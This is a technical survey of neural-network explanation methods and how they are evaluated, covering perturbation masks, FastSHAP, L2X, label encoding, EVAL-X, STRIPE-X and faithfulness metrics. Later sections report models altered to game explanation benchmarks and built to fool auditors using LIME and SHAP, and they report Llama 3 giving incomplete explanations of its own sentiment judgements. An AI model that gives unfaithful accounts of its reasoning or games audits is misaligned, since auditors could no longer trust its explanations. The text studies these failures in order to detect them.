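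Mu and Andreas tested separately how neurons affect the output. They looked for neurons with a large weight on some class and edited images to match or contradict those neurons' formulas. One neuron that raises the score for "swimming hole" responds to water that is not blue. When they made the water blue, the prediction changed to "grotto", and several other networks made the same mistake. Pasting an igloo into a corridor changed the prediction to "clean room" in the network they had studied, but not in the others. So the formulas can suggest ways to fool a model, but the edits don't isolate one neuron's effect, because they change many neurons at once. Mu and Andreas themselves warn against treating the explanations as causal proof.

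Changing the activations themselves tests the causal claim more directly. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) did this for a language model, using descriptions of its neurons written by OpenAI's GPT-4. On most tasks, the neurons selected using these descriptions had about as much effect as randomly chosen ones. Selecting neurons by how well their activation correlated with the target pattern worked far better. In the first layer, the 20% with the highest correlation accounted for 80% of the causal effect. Correlation can therefore help locate the neurons that matter, but these were groups of hundreds, and changing a single neuron did not alter the model's behaviour in any of the tasks.

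## Masks that keep or delete parts of the input

The causal test of a neuron can also be applied to an input, by deleting part of an image and running the model again. Occlusion deletes one feature at a time, so it misses effects that appear only when several features are deleted together. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, search for the best deletion instead.

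### The smallest deletion that hides an object

Their candidates are masks. A mask $m$ gives each pixel $u$ a value between 0 and 1, where 1 keeps the pixel, 0 deletes it and values in between weaken it. The objective is

$$\min_{m}\ \lambda \sum_u \big(1 - m(u)\big) + f_c(x_m),$$

where $x_m$ is the image after the deletion and $f_c$ is the network's score for a class $c$, such as "truck". The first term charges a price $\lambda$ for each deleted pixel, and the second is low when the network no longer recognises the object. Fong and Vedaldi also consider the opposite problem, keeping as little as possible while the score stays high. The two can have quite different solutions. In a photograph of two dogs, a deletion has to cover both, but keeping one of them is probably enough for the class "dog".

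A photograph has no natural value for an absent pixel, so Fong and Vedaldi try replacing deleted pixels with a constant colour, random noise or a strong blur, and use the blur by default. They search for the mask by gradient descent, with 300 steps per image, so the result may be only a local optimum.

Anyone can check such an explanation by editing the image. For one photograph of chocolate sauce, the mask covered a spoon, and blurring the spoon lowered the chocolate sauce score more than blurring the jar of sauce did. The training images for this class seem to contain more spoons than jars. For a photograph of a truck, another method had highlighted the back bumper, but blurring the bumper raised the truck score from 0.717 to 0.850.

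### Masks that fool the network

Without further restrictions, the search often finds masks that delete nothing a person would recognise. In one of Fong and Vedaldi's examples, the mask added fine swirls along the rim of a cup, and the network no longer recognised the image. In another, the mask added sharp-edged shapes to the sky instead of deleting a pole. These masks solve the stated problem well. They correctly show how the network behaves, but only on images unlike any it normally receives.

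Suppose a score is the sum of small contributions from the pixels, and in a patch of sky these alternate between +0.01 and −0.01 like the squares of a chessboard. Deleting an 8-by-8 square of pixels there doesn't change the score, because the contributions cancel. Deleting only the 32 positive pixels lowers the score by 0.32, although the sky as a whole is irrelevant. A mask with a separate value for each of 50,176 pixels can single out such patterns.

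Fong and Vedaldi use three remedies, and each would remove the chessboard:

- **A coarse mask.** They optimise only 28 by 28 values and enlarge the result eightfold. Each value then controls roughly one 8 by 8 square, so the mask can't separate the positive pixels from the negative ones.
- **A smoothness penalty.** It adds up the cubed differences between neighbouring mask values. The chessboard pattern has 128 jumps from 0 to 1, whereas deleting the whole square has only 32, around its edge. Because of the cube, soft edges are cheaper still: a jump in one step costs 1, while four steps of a quarter cost 1/16 in total.
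- **Jitter.** They shift the image against the mask by a few random pixels and minimise the average score. After a shift of one pixel, the chessboard mask deletes the negative contributions and raises the score by 0.32, so its average effect is zero.

Blurring also helps because it creates fewer sharp contrasts than noise or a constant colour. To check that the masks did not depend on the blur, Fong and Vedaldi simplified them and applied them to 5,000 photographs with all three kinds of deletion. The scores fell quickly with each kind.

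The remedies restrict what the explanation can show, so a coarse mask may miss a fine texture that the network relies on. Fong and Vedaldi found that their method did not produce clear masks for very small objects, which they attribute to the penalties. In a test of whether an explanation's highest point lies on the named object, their method succeeded 37% of the time, compared with 51% for the best method and 28% for always choosing the centre of the image. They had not expected it to do well, because the smallest region that decides the classification may be something other than the named object, such as a spoon.

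### A fixed area instead of a price

Like POE's weights, the price $\lambda$ is hard to choose, because it compares quantities that have no common unit. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, therefore fix the area. For a chosen fraction $a$ of the image, they look for

$$m_a = \arg\max_{m \in \mathcal{M},\ \text{area}(m) = a} f_c(x_m),$$

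the mask that keeps exactly this fraction and has the highest score. The set $\mathcal{M}$ contains only smooth masks. They then take the smallest area whose best mask reaches a required score, such as the score of the whole image, and call the result an extremal perturbation.

Fixing the mask's area can also find solutions that penalising area cannot. Suppose the network needs two parts of the image together, so the best score is 0 for a mask that keeps nothing, 0.1 for one that keeps 10% of the image and 0.9 for one that keeps 20%. The 10% mask beats the empty mask only if the penalty per tenth of the image is below 0.1, and it beats the 20% mask only if the penalty is above 0.8. No penalty satisfies both conditions, so penalising area never produces the 10% mask.

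To enforce the area constraint, Fong and colleagues sort the mask's values and penalise their squared distance from the sorted values of a perfect mask, which are zeros followed by ones. For four pixels and an area of one half, the values 0.1, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9 have a squared distance of 0.1 from the target 0, 0, 1, 1. Four values of 0.5 have the same total area but a squared distance of 1, so the penalty also pushes each value towards 0 or 1. The penalty can be given a very large weight, since it is zero for any mask that satisfies the constraint.

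Ordinary smoothing averages each mask value with its neighbours, so an isolated kept pixel would drop below 1. Fong and colleagues replace the average with a maximum weighted by distance. A kept pixel then stays at 1, and the mask around it fades no faster than the weights do.

*Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* argues that one extremal mask describes a whole family of deletions, because no smaller mask reaches the same score. This is true only if the search finds the best mask for every area. In practice, the method runs a gradient search at six areas between 5% and 80% of the input, so when it returns a 20% mask, a 15% mask might still reach the same score.

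A high score may not mean that the kept region explains the original prediction. For a photograph of a porcupine, keeping about 15% of the image gave a higher score than keeping all of it. The objective rewards such a mask even though it changes the network's output.

### Size against expected distortion

Macdonald, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions*, count a change in either direction as an error. They keep the features in a set $S$, fill in the rest at random to get an input $y$, and define the expected distortion

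$$D(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[\tfrac12 (f(x) - f(y))^2\big], \qquad R(\epsilon) = \min\{|S| : D(S) \le \epsilon\}.$$

$R(\epsilon)$ is the smallest number of features that keeps the distortion within $\epsilon$. The terms come from lossy compression, where the question is how short a description can be if the reconstruction may contain some error. For a classifier that outputs 0 or 1, $D(S)$ is half the probability that the prediction changes. The approved loan applicant's two-feature rule has exceptions in 2% of cases, so its distortion is 0.01.

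Since even an approximately smallest set is hard to find in the worst case, Macdonald and colleagues replace the set with scores $s$ between 0 and 1. Each input value becomes a mixture of the original and random noise $n_i$, $s_i x_i + (1-s_i) n_i$, and they minimise $D(s) + \lambda \sum_i s_i$ by gradient descent. This brings back the weight $\lambda$, which they chose by trying values on one image per dataset. It also allows explanations that don't correspond to any set of pixels, such as a score of 0.5 everywhere, which would leave a faint copy of the whole image.

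Computing the expectation by sampling would take many runs of the network at every step. Macdonald and colleagues instead pass a mean and a variance through the network layer by layer. Gaussian noise stays Gaussian through a linear layer but not through the activation $\max(0,z)$, so they compute the mean and variance of the activation's output and treat it as Gaussian. This is fast, but it requires access to the network's weights, and approximation errors may accumulate.

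They tested the method by starting from a random image, restoring the original pixels in order of their scores and measuring how quickly the distortion fell. On 50 handwritten digits, the distortion fell fastest with their method. On 50 colour photographs, their method was best only while few pixels were restored. As with POE, the test measures the same quantity that the method minimises, but it compares explanations of different lengths fairly because it covers the whole curve of size against distortion.

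Later versions changed the candidates and the noise. *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Black-box Model Decisions* (2021) applies the objective to other representations of a signal and tests it on images, audio and simulations of cities. *The Mathematics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) fixes the number of features to keep, much like fixing the area, and mentions noise that better matches the data.

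The match matters because Gaussian noise around a few kept strokes does not look like a digit, just as most of the houses that Koriche and colleagues sampled could not exist. Random noise averages out the quirks of any single filling, as jitter does, but every filling can be unnatural in the same way. One alternative is to train a second model to handle inputs with gaps.

### A network that outputs Shapley values

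Optimising a mask for one image can take thousands of steps. For example, running Fong and colleagues' method for 1,600 steps at each of six mask areas takes 9,600 steps. Amortised methods instead train an explanation function on a whole dataset. Training takes a long time, but the function then explains each new input in a single pass.

For Shapley values, the right output is already defined, and the difficulty is to train a network without first computing it for thousands of inputs. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *FastSHAP*, do this by minimising KernelSHAP's regression error over all inputs at once:

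$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{S}\Big[\big(v_x(S) - v_x(\varnothing) - \sum_{i \in S} \phi_i(x)\big)^2\Big].$$

Here $\phi(x)$ is the network's vector of scores, and the sets $S$ are sampled with probability proportional to the Shapley kernel. For each $x$, the Shapley values minimise the inner average if the scores are required to add up to the change in output. A sufficiently flexible network with enough data can therefore reach the optimum for every input.

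Without the proviso, the best scores for an applicant with a high income, a house and a guarantor, when the lender requires the income and either of the other two, are 0.6, 0.1 and 0.1 respectively. These add up to 0.8 instead of 1. FastSHAP can spread the missing 0.2 equally across the three features, which gives the Shapley values of 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. The correction is the same for every feature because the kernel treats all features alike. Jethani and colleagues omitted this correction in their image experiments, which at the optimum would not change the ranking of the image regions.

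One method defines the output when features are absent by training a second model on inputs with random gaps to match the original model's output on the complete input. At its optimum, the second model returns the original model's average output over inputs that share the visible features. This avoids running the original model on unnatural images, but the explanations also depend on how well the second model has learned. The method also gives a duplicate income column half the credit, even if the original model ignores that column.

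On three tabular datasets, KernelSHAP needed 1,200 to 2,000 model runs per input to match the accuracy FastSHAP reached in one pass, and the best sampling method needed 200 to 500. Explaining 1,000 photographs from a small ten-class dataset took FastSHAP 0.04 minutes and KernelSHAP 1,089.5 minutes. Training FastSHAP took 146 minutes, so it saves time overall from about the 135th photograph. On another image dataset, training took 694 minutes, and FastSHAP saves time only after about 1,500 images.

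Language models can make the training harder. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) reports that FastSHAP with BERT, a pretrained text model, was unstable and took three days to converge on one A100 GPU. Two language models had to fit into memory, which left room for only one text at a time and 32 sets of words. The paper treats this as equivalent to learning the unreliable estimates that KernelSHAP produces from 32 sets. But if training draws new sets each time, small samples add noise without changing the optimum. *Stochastic Amortization* (2024) relies on the similar fact that errors averaging to zero cancel under a squared-error loss, which lets it train networks on noisy Shapley estimates.

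### Training the selector and the predictor together

L2X, which *Learning to Explain* (2018) introduced, has no such target. One network, the selector, chooses $k$ features of each input. Another, the predictor $q$, receives only those features and predicts the label $y$. Training adjusts both to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log q(y \mid x_S)\big],$$

the average log-probability that the predictor gives to the correct label. To use this as a post-hoc explanation, one takes the labels from the model, since labels from the data would produce an explanation of the data.

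This objective is a form of mutual information, the amount by which seeing the explanation reduces uncertainty about $y$. It equals $H(y) - H(y \mid \text{explanation})$, where the entropy $H$ measures uncertainty. No predictor can achieve an average log-probability above $-H(y \mid \text{explanation})$, and one with the correct probabilities reaches this bound. Maximising over both networks therefore finds the selections that are most informative about the label. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Personalized Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) instead counts only information that a particular user does not already have.

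The selector can reveal the class through its choice of features, because the predictor receives their positions as well as their values. Suppose images come from two equally common classes, A and B, and their corner pixels are always black. The selector shows the top-left pixel for every image in A and the bottom-right pixel for every image in B. The predictor learns to answer A when the top-left pixel is visible and B otherwise, and is always right. The explanation therefore contains one bit of information about the class, the maximum possible. But a user who learned only that the top-left pixel was black would still have to guess the class.

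This is encoding, because the choice of pixel reveals the prediction and the pixel's value plays no part. The shape of the mask also changed the output in the example of the swirls on the cup, but that network was fixed, so the mask could only exploit weaknesses the network already had. Here the predictor adapts to whatever code the selector uses.

The choice of very few features is enough to encode a label. The position of one visible pixel out of 784 can represent any of 784 messages, and a digit classifier needs only ten. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) prove in *Have We Learned to Explain?* that if the input determines the label and there are at least as many features as classes, a jointly trained method that penalises each selected feature will select at most one at its optimum. When the label is uncertain, the choice of features can also encode probabilities.

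They also prove that such methods leave out features that only decide which other features matter. For example, in patients with chest pain, a heart scan may best predict survival when the level of troponin, a sign of heart injury, is abnormal, while a chest X-ray may be more useful when the level is normal. A selector can show the predictor the scan for one group and the X-ray for the other. The predictor can infer the troponin level from this choice, so troponin never appears in the explanation.

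### EVAL-X and REAL-X

To detect encoding, Jethani and colleagues train a separate predictor on random selections, in which each feature is visible with probability one half regardless of the input. The positions of the visible features then carry no information about the label, so the predictor can't learn to infer the label from them. Their test, EVAL-X, feeds a method's selections to this predictor. In the example with two corner pixels, the predictor's accuracy would be 50%.

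REAL-X uses the same kind of predictor during training. The selector maximises the predictor's log-probability minus a penalty for each feature shown, while the predictor learns only from random selections. As a control, Jethani and colleagues built BASE-X, which works like REAL-X but trains the two networks jointly. They also tested INVASE, an earlier joint method with a penalty per feature. The results for handwritten digits were:

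| Method | Accuracy of its own predictor | Accuracy under EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

L2X reached 96.0% by showing a single pixel, almost certainly because its choice of pixel encoded the prediction. The gap between BASE-X and REAL-X is the best evidence that joint training causes this encoding, since their training procedures are otherwise the same.

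The exact figures under EVAL-X are less trustworthy. With 784 pixels, nearly every random selection shows between 350 and 434 of them, so EVAL-X's predictor, too, has almost no training on images with one visible pixel. Jethani and colleagues compared it with separate models trained for each set of features, though, and found similar results. The methods also showed different numbers of pixels. For each method, the researchers picked the setting with the fewest features whose own predictor stayed within five percentage points of a model given the full image, a rule that favours settings that encode.

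On chest X-rays, about half of which showed an enlarged heart, L2X's accuracy fell from 75.0% to 54.0% under EVAL-X, and BASE-X's fell from 74.3% to 51.7%. Two radiologists ranked the four methods on 50 X-rays by whether the visible parts were enough for a diagnosis. REAL-X ranked best, with an average rank of 1.08, followed by BASE-X with 2.29.

In synthetic data where one feature decided which others mattered, REAL-X always selected that feature, while the other methods did so between 24% and 62% of the time. But REAL-X also selected some irrelevant features, which on one of these datasets made up 10.7% of its selections, compared with 1.3% of INVASE's. EVAL-X can also miss encoding designed to pass it, as *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) showed by constructing text explanations of this kind.

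### A definition of encoding

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, give the problem a formal definition. Let $E_v$ be 1 if the explanation selects the set of features $v$, and 0 otherwise. The explanation encodes if, for some selections that actually occur,

$$y \not\perp E_v \mid x_v,$$

which means that the label still depends on whether the explanation chose $v$ once we know the values of the features in $v$. In the corner example, every image has a black top-left pixel, but those for which the selector shows it all belong to A. An explanation that always shows the same features cannot encode, however useless it is, because its choice never varies.

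The definition also covers selectors that point to a misleading value. For example, in the review "The movie was not great, but the day was terrible", a selector might infer the verdict from "not great" but select "terrible", which describes the day, because that word is more strongly associated with bad reviews.

Puli and colleagues compare tests of explanations on three random bits $a$, $b$ and $c$. The label equals $a$ with probability 0.9 if $c=1$, and equals $b$ with probability 0.9 if $c=0$. A selector that shows $a$ when $c=1$ and $b$ when $c=0$ encodes, since its choice reveals $c$. The average log-probabilities, with higher values better, work out as follows:

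| What the explanation shows | Jointly trained predictor | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| always $c$ | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| always $a$ | −0.61 | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| $a$ if $c=1$, $b$ if $c=0$ (encodes) | −0.33 | −0.44 | −2.48 |
| $c$ and the bit that matters | −0.33 | −0.33 | −0.33 |

A jointly trained predictor does not distinguish the encoding explanation from the full one. EVAL-X does, because knowing only the value of $a$ gives 70% accuracy in predicting the label, not 90%. Puli and colleagues prove that the explanation with the best EVAL-X score never encodes, a property they call weak detection. ROAR, which retrains a model after removing the selected features, lacks even this property. Once the one relevant bit is removed, the remaining bits don't help predict the label, so ROAR gives the encoding explanation its best possible score.

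Weak detection is not enough when an explanation has to be short. If only one bit may be shown, the encoding selector has the best available EVAL-X score. REAL-X optimises nearly the same quantity, and it also encoded when Puli and colleagues limited it to one feature. It matched this kind of selector on at least 80% of the inputs in a simulation, and on every image in a task where the colour of one part determined which of two animal pictures set the label. REAL-X prevents arbitrary codes like the corner pixels, but under a tight limit it can still leave out the feature that decides which others matter.

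Puli and colleagues' own test, STRIPE-X, subtracts a penalty from the EVAL-X score. The penalty is a weight $\alpha$ times the mutual information between $y$ and $E_v$ given the visible values, and it is zero exactly when the explanation does not encode. In the three-bit example, this mutual information is about 0.10, so the encoding explanation scores below all the others for any $\alpha$ above 2.5. Puli and colleagues used $\alpha = 20$. On the animal pictures, the three encoding explanations scored between −0.87 and −5.95, and the two non-encoding ones scored −0.38 and −0.61.

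They describe STRIPE-X as a strong detector, meaning that it ranks every explanation that does not encode above every one that does. The theorem is weaker, because the $\alpha$ it requires depends on the two explanations being compared. Suppose an explanation shows $c$ and the relevant bit in 99% of cases but leaves out $c$ in the other 1%, which an irrelevant feature picks out. This explanation encodes, but so slightly that with $\alpha = 20$ it still scores −0.33, far above an explanation that always shows $c$. That ranking seems right, so the mistake may be to demand strict separation. The score is more useful as a one-sided test. An explanation that does not encode never scores below $-H(y)$, which is −0.69 for two equally likely labels, so a lower score indicates encoding if the estimates are accurate.

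Puli and colleagues applied this alarm to Llama 3, a language model Meta released in 2024. They wrote film reviews of the form "My day was resplendent and the movie was hollow", followed by either "That is it" or "oh wait, reverse the adjectives". They asked the model for each review's sentiment and all the words it had based its choice on. The explanations scored −2.78. In more than 70% of cases, the model listed the adjective that applied to the film but left out the second sentence, which determined which adjective applied. Someone who saw only "hollow" would not know that a different second sentence would have reversed the verdict.

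## Searching for the explanation that scores best on a benchmark

REAL-X trains its selector on nearly the same score that EVAL-X uses to judge explanations. Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, extend this idea to other benchmarks. They argue that if a metric measures quality, it is simpler to search for the explanation with the best score than to invent another heuristic explainer and score it afterwards. They call such metrics solvable because the score depends only on the model, the input and the explanation, which are all available to whoever computes the explanation.

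One objection is that, by Goodhart's law, a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once somebody optimises it directly. The best-scoring explanation might score well because of a quirk in the formula, without being any more informative about the model.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Zhou and Shah optimise comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which they consider the most widely used metrics of this kind. The earlier four-feature example applied both metrics to only the top two features, but Zhou and Shah average each metric over every possible number of top words.

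Let the text $x$ have $L$ words, and let $f$ be the probability of the class that the model predicted for the full text. An explanation ranks the words. Write $x^{-l}$ for the text without its $l$ top-ranked words, and $x^{+l}$ for those $l$ words alone. Comprehensiveness $\kappa$ and sufficiency $\sigma$ are

$$\kappa = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{l=0}^{L}\big[f(x) - f(x^{-l})\big], \qquad \sigma = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{l=0}^{L}\big[f(x) - f(x^{+l})\big].$$

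Comprehensiveness is high if deleting words from the top of the ranking lowers the output quickly. Sufficiency is low if a few top words are enough to restore the output. Suppose a model gives the review "great film" a 0.9 probability of being positive. It gives "great" alone the same probability, but gives "film" alone and an empty text only 0.5. Ranking "great" first gives a comprehensiveness of $\kappa = (0 + 0.4 + 0.4)/3 \approx 0.27$ and a sufficiency of $\sigma = (0.4 + 0 + 0)/3 \approx 0.13$.

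Zhou and Shah combine the two into one objective:

$$\Delta = \kappa - \sigma = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{l=0}^{L}\big[f(x^{+l}) - f(x^{-l})\big].$$

The output on the full text cancels, so each term compares the top $l$ words with the rest of the text. Reversing the ranking changes the sign of $\Delta$ but not its size, so ranking "film" first, for instance, gives −0.13. A random ranking therefore scores zero on average, which makes $\Delta$ easier to interpret than either of its parts.

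Zhou and Shah treat the popularity of these metrics as loose evidence of their quality. Chan, Kong and Guanqing (2022) provide better evidence in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*. They found that the two metrics were better than other faithfulness metrics at telling faithful explanations from random ones, and took less computation. For images, researchers usually report the areas under deletion and insertion curves. Sarpong and Commey caution that both curves depend on what replaces the missing pixels.

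### Searching among rankings

Two other metrics need no search, because Occlusion, which scores each word by the effect of deleting it alone, gives the best possible explanation. One metric asks whether deleting the top-ranked word changes the predicted class. With two classes, the prediction changes when the probability of the originally predicted class falls below one half, so if deleting any single word changes the prediction, deleting the word that causes the largest drop does too. The other metric is the rank correlation between the explanation's scores and the effects of deleting single words, which is 1 for Occlusion because its scores are those effects.

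The argument about the predicted class is exact only for two classes. With four, deleting one word might lower the predicted class's probability from 40% to 30% and still leave it ahead of the other three classes, at about 23% each. Deleting another word might lower it only to 38% but raise one other class to 42%, which changes the prediction.

Anyone who accepts either metric as the measure of quality has no reason to use any method but Occlusion. It may be more sensible to reject the metric, since deleting words individually misses the joint effect of words like "great, superb and beautiful" in one review.

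Comprehensiveness and sufficiency also count larger deletions, so finding the best explanation takes a search. The search is manageable because the metrics are value-agnostic and additive. Value-agnostic means that only the order of the scores matters, so there are at most $L!$ different explanations to compare. Because the metrics are additive and each term of the sum depends only on the words ranked so far, one can also score an unfinished ranking.

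Beam search uses both properties. It fills the ranking from the top and, at each step, keeps the $B$ unfinished rankings with the best partial scores. A sentence of 19 words has about $1.2 \times 10^{17}$ complete rankings, but with $B = 100$ beam search examines only about 15,700 unfinished ones.

The beam search may miss the best ranking, because a ranking that starts poorly can still have the best total. An exact search does not need to try every order, which Zhou and Shah consider impossible at this length. Each term depends only on which words are in the top $l$, not on their order, so the search can build the best order for each set of words from the best orders of smaller sets. For 19 words this requires $2^{19}$, or 524,288, runs of the model, about 17 times as many as a beam search that never reuses a result. An exact search could therefore find the best ranking for a sentence of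 average length, but a 40-word sentence would need about a trillion runs.

A value-agnostic metric also leaves the sizes of the scores undetermined. The search returns whole numbers, from $L$ for the top word down to 1. Zhou and Shah then subtract a constant from all of them, chosen so that as many scores as possible have the same sign as the word's Occlusion score. A reader can see that one word ranks above another, but not whether it matters slightly more or ten times as much. Zhou and Shah accept this because many tools show only the top few words, but it is a serious limitation for a user who wants to predict the size of a change, as with infidelity.

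### Results on text and images

Zhou and Shah explained the predictions of RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, adapted to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The sentences averaged 19 words.

| Explanation | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Difference $\Delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 0.740 | 0.020 | 0.720 |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 | 0.649 |
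| SHAP | 0.612 | 0.034 | 0.578 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.525 | 0.044 | 0.481 |
| Occlusion | 0.509 | 0.040 | 0.469 |
| Gradient | 0.327 | 0.108 | 0.218 |
| Random | 0.218 | 0.212 | 0.006 |

Beam search optimised the metric in the last column, so LIME's result there is more informative. LIME reached 90% of beam search's score without optimising that metric. Beam search also came first in the other two columns. Shanklin and colleagues proved that the two metrics can favour different explanations, but the conflict seems to have been mild on these sentences.

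The search took 4.37 seconds per sentence, slightly less than LIME's 4.75. Keeping only one unfinished ranking at a time cut this to 0.38 seconds and still gave a score of 0.697. The search would be slower on longer texts, because the number of unfinished rankings grows with the square of the length. In *Normalized AOPC*, Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024) kept only five unfinished rankings at a time, but still needed about ten minutes per text of 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) to find the best and worst possible rankings.

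Images have far too many pixels for this approach. In *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) instead train a network to produce the ranking in one pass, much as FastSHAP does for Shapley values. At each training step they draw a random number $k$, keep the $k$ top-ranked pixels and reward the network if the classifier still gives its original prediction a high probability. Zhou and Shah had already optimised these curves directly for text, although Møller and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, nobody had done so before them.

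On 1,000 photographs and four image classifiers, the network had the highest average score, 0.494, compared with 0.422 for RISE, a method that tries many random masks. The network came first on three of the classifiers but fifth on VGG16, where RISE scored 0.139 higher. This score is the network's own objective, so it cannot have found the true optimum on VGG16. Møller and colleagues suspect that the network sometimes focuses on the wrong area because, once trained, it predicts a ranking without checking it against the classifier's output.

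### Signs of Goodhart's law

If the search had exploited the formula for $\Delta$, its explanations should do badly on related metrics. Zhou and Shah tested this on the same sentences:

| Metric | Beam search | LIME | Occlusion | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions changed by deleting the top word (higher is better) | 25.0% | 25.5% | 26.4% | 3.4% |
| Share of words deleted before the prediction changes (lower is better) | 25.2% | 28.1% | 40.6% | 72.3% |
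| Correlation with the effects of single deletions (higher is better) | 0.438 | 0.527 | 1.000 | 0.004 |
| Correlation between insertion and output (higher is better) | 0.423 | 0.342 | 0.396 | 0.599 |

Beam search did best on the share of words deleted before the prediction changes. This metric is closely related to comprehensiveness, since both depend on how the output falls as the top-ranked words are deleted. The result is therefore only weak evidence against Goodhart's law. In the first row, Occlusion's 26.4% is the highest rate any explanation can reach, and both beam search and LIME came close to it.

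LIME did clearly better than beam search on the correlation with single deletions, probably because of the lower part of beam search's rankings. Once the decisive words are removed, the order of the remaining words hardly affects $\Delta$, so the search does little to optimise that order, but a rank correlation counts every word.

The last metric inserts words from the bottom of the ranking upwards and rewards a steady rise in the output. A good ranking puts words that count against the prediction at the bottom, such as "boring" in a positive review. Inserting these words first makes the output fall before it rises. A random ranking mixes them with the others, so the output rises more steadily. Zhou and Shah conclude that the metric is flawed, and their conclusion is supported by the fact that random rankings score best on it.

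Zhou and Shah also considered whether the search might exploit the model. A word could get a high rank because deleting it happens to change the output for one particular fragment of the sentence, even though it matters in hardly any other. They tested this by adding random noise to the word ranks. With noise of standard deviation 4, the largest they used, two neighbouring words change places about 43% of the time, and words five places apart about 19%. An explanation that relies on accidental effects should score much worse after such changes. Beam search's scores for comprehensiveness and for the share of deleted words fell slightly faster than those of the other methods, so the search may have exploited the model a little, but its scores were still the best.

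In the strongest test, Zhou and Shah used models whose behaviour they had arranged in advance. They gave the film reviews random labels, which the original text could not predict, and then changed the text to match the labels. A model trained on these reviews can be accurate only by using the changes, so a good explanation should rank the changed words highest. The next table shows the share of these words that ranked at the top (among the first five, for example, if five words were changed).

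| Change to the text | Beam search | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| One added word, both classes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| One added sentence, both classes | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| One added sentence, one class only | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| Replaced words, both classes | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Replaced words, one class only | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.62 |

Beam search did best when only one class had an added sentence. Deleting that sentence turns the text into a typical member of the other class, so the deletion scores highly on comprehensiveness. When both classes have added sentences, deleting "I like this movie." leaves a text with neither a positive nor a negative addition, and the training data contained no such texts. For the replacements, Zhou and Shah used "the" in one class and "a" in the other, and similar pairs of pronouns and punctuation marks. Deleting "the" does not turn it into "a",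 so deletions alone cannot produce a text of the other class.

Even in the setting where the beam search clearly won, LIME placed the lowest-ranked word of the added sentence higher on average, 32% of the way down its ranking compared with 38% for the beam search.

Zhou and Shah say their findings largely dispel the concerns about direct optimisation. This is fair if the concern was that the search would return nonsense. But the evidence on text comes from one classifier and one dataset, and the planted changes show that the highest-scoring explanation is not always the most accurate.

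The advantage of this test over the others is that an explainer cannot optimise the score directly. That would require knowing which words the researchers had changed, just as optimising a classifier's test accuracy directly would require the hidden test labels. But researchers can plant only some kinds of behaviour, and those may be unlike what a model learns from ordinary data.

### Changing the model instead of the explanation

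Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues criticise the same two metrics much more harshly in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*. They changed the model and left the explanations as they were. Both metrics are computed by running the model on texts with many words missing, which look quite different from ordinary texts. A model can therefore be made to behave differently on the incomplete texts, which can give it almost any score while its predictions and explanations for ordinary texts stay the same.

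They took the top 10% of the words as the explanation and added comprehensiveness to sufficiency, reversing the sign of sufficiency so that higher is better. The sum is $\Delta$ for a single length, and it cannot exceed 1. On film reviews, LIME's explanations of the original model scored 0.37 and randomly chosen words scored −0.05. With the altered model, randomly chosen words scored 0.77, higher than LIME's score on the original, so the benchmark is not measuring the quality of explanations.

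These results are compatible with those of Zhou and Shah, because a score depends on both the explanation and the model, and each paper optimises only one of them. Zhou and Shah search over explanations of a fixed model, so a higher score does reflect how that model responds to missing words. Hsia and colleagues keep the explanations fixed and alter the model's response to missing words, so a higher score reflects only the alteration. This second kind of improvement is of no use to an auditor who has to explain one given model, but it would raise a developer's score on a benchmark that compares several developers' models and explanations.

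Beam search relies only on the model's behaviour on incomplete texts, so a developer who controls that behaviour could still mislead the auditor. Others have built models that mislead LIME and SHAP, and Zhou and Shah advise checking, before anyone deploys their explainer, whether someone could do the same to it. Hase, Xie and Bansal proposed one remedy in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021), which also introduced several earlier search algorithms for explanations. They include texts with randomly masked words in the model's training, so that incomplete texts are no longer unusual for the model. This requires control over the training, so it does not help someone who has to explain a finished model.

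Scores can mislead even when nobody manipulates anything. Edin and colleagues compare two linear models of four yes-or-no features, all equal to 1. One has weights 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4, and the other has weights 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. Both models output 1, and the weights are a perfectly accurate explanation of each. Deleting the features one by one, starting with the largest weight, lowers the first model's output by a total of 0.4, then 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, an average of 0.75. The average for the second model is 0.90. The second explanation scores higher only because its model relies mostly on one feature.

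Edin and colleagues correct for differences in the scores that models allow. For a given model and text, they find the highest and lowest scores any ranking can reach, and report where the explanation lies between them. Beam search, run once for each limit, approximates these scores well. On short restaurant and shop reviews, the upper limit averaged about 0.3 for one language model and 0.8 for another, so a raw score of 0.25 would be nearly perfect for the first and poor for the second. They found eleven published studies that compare raw scores across models.

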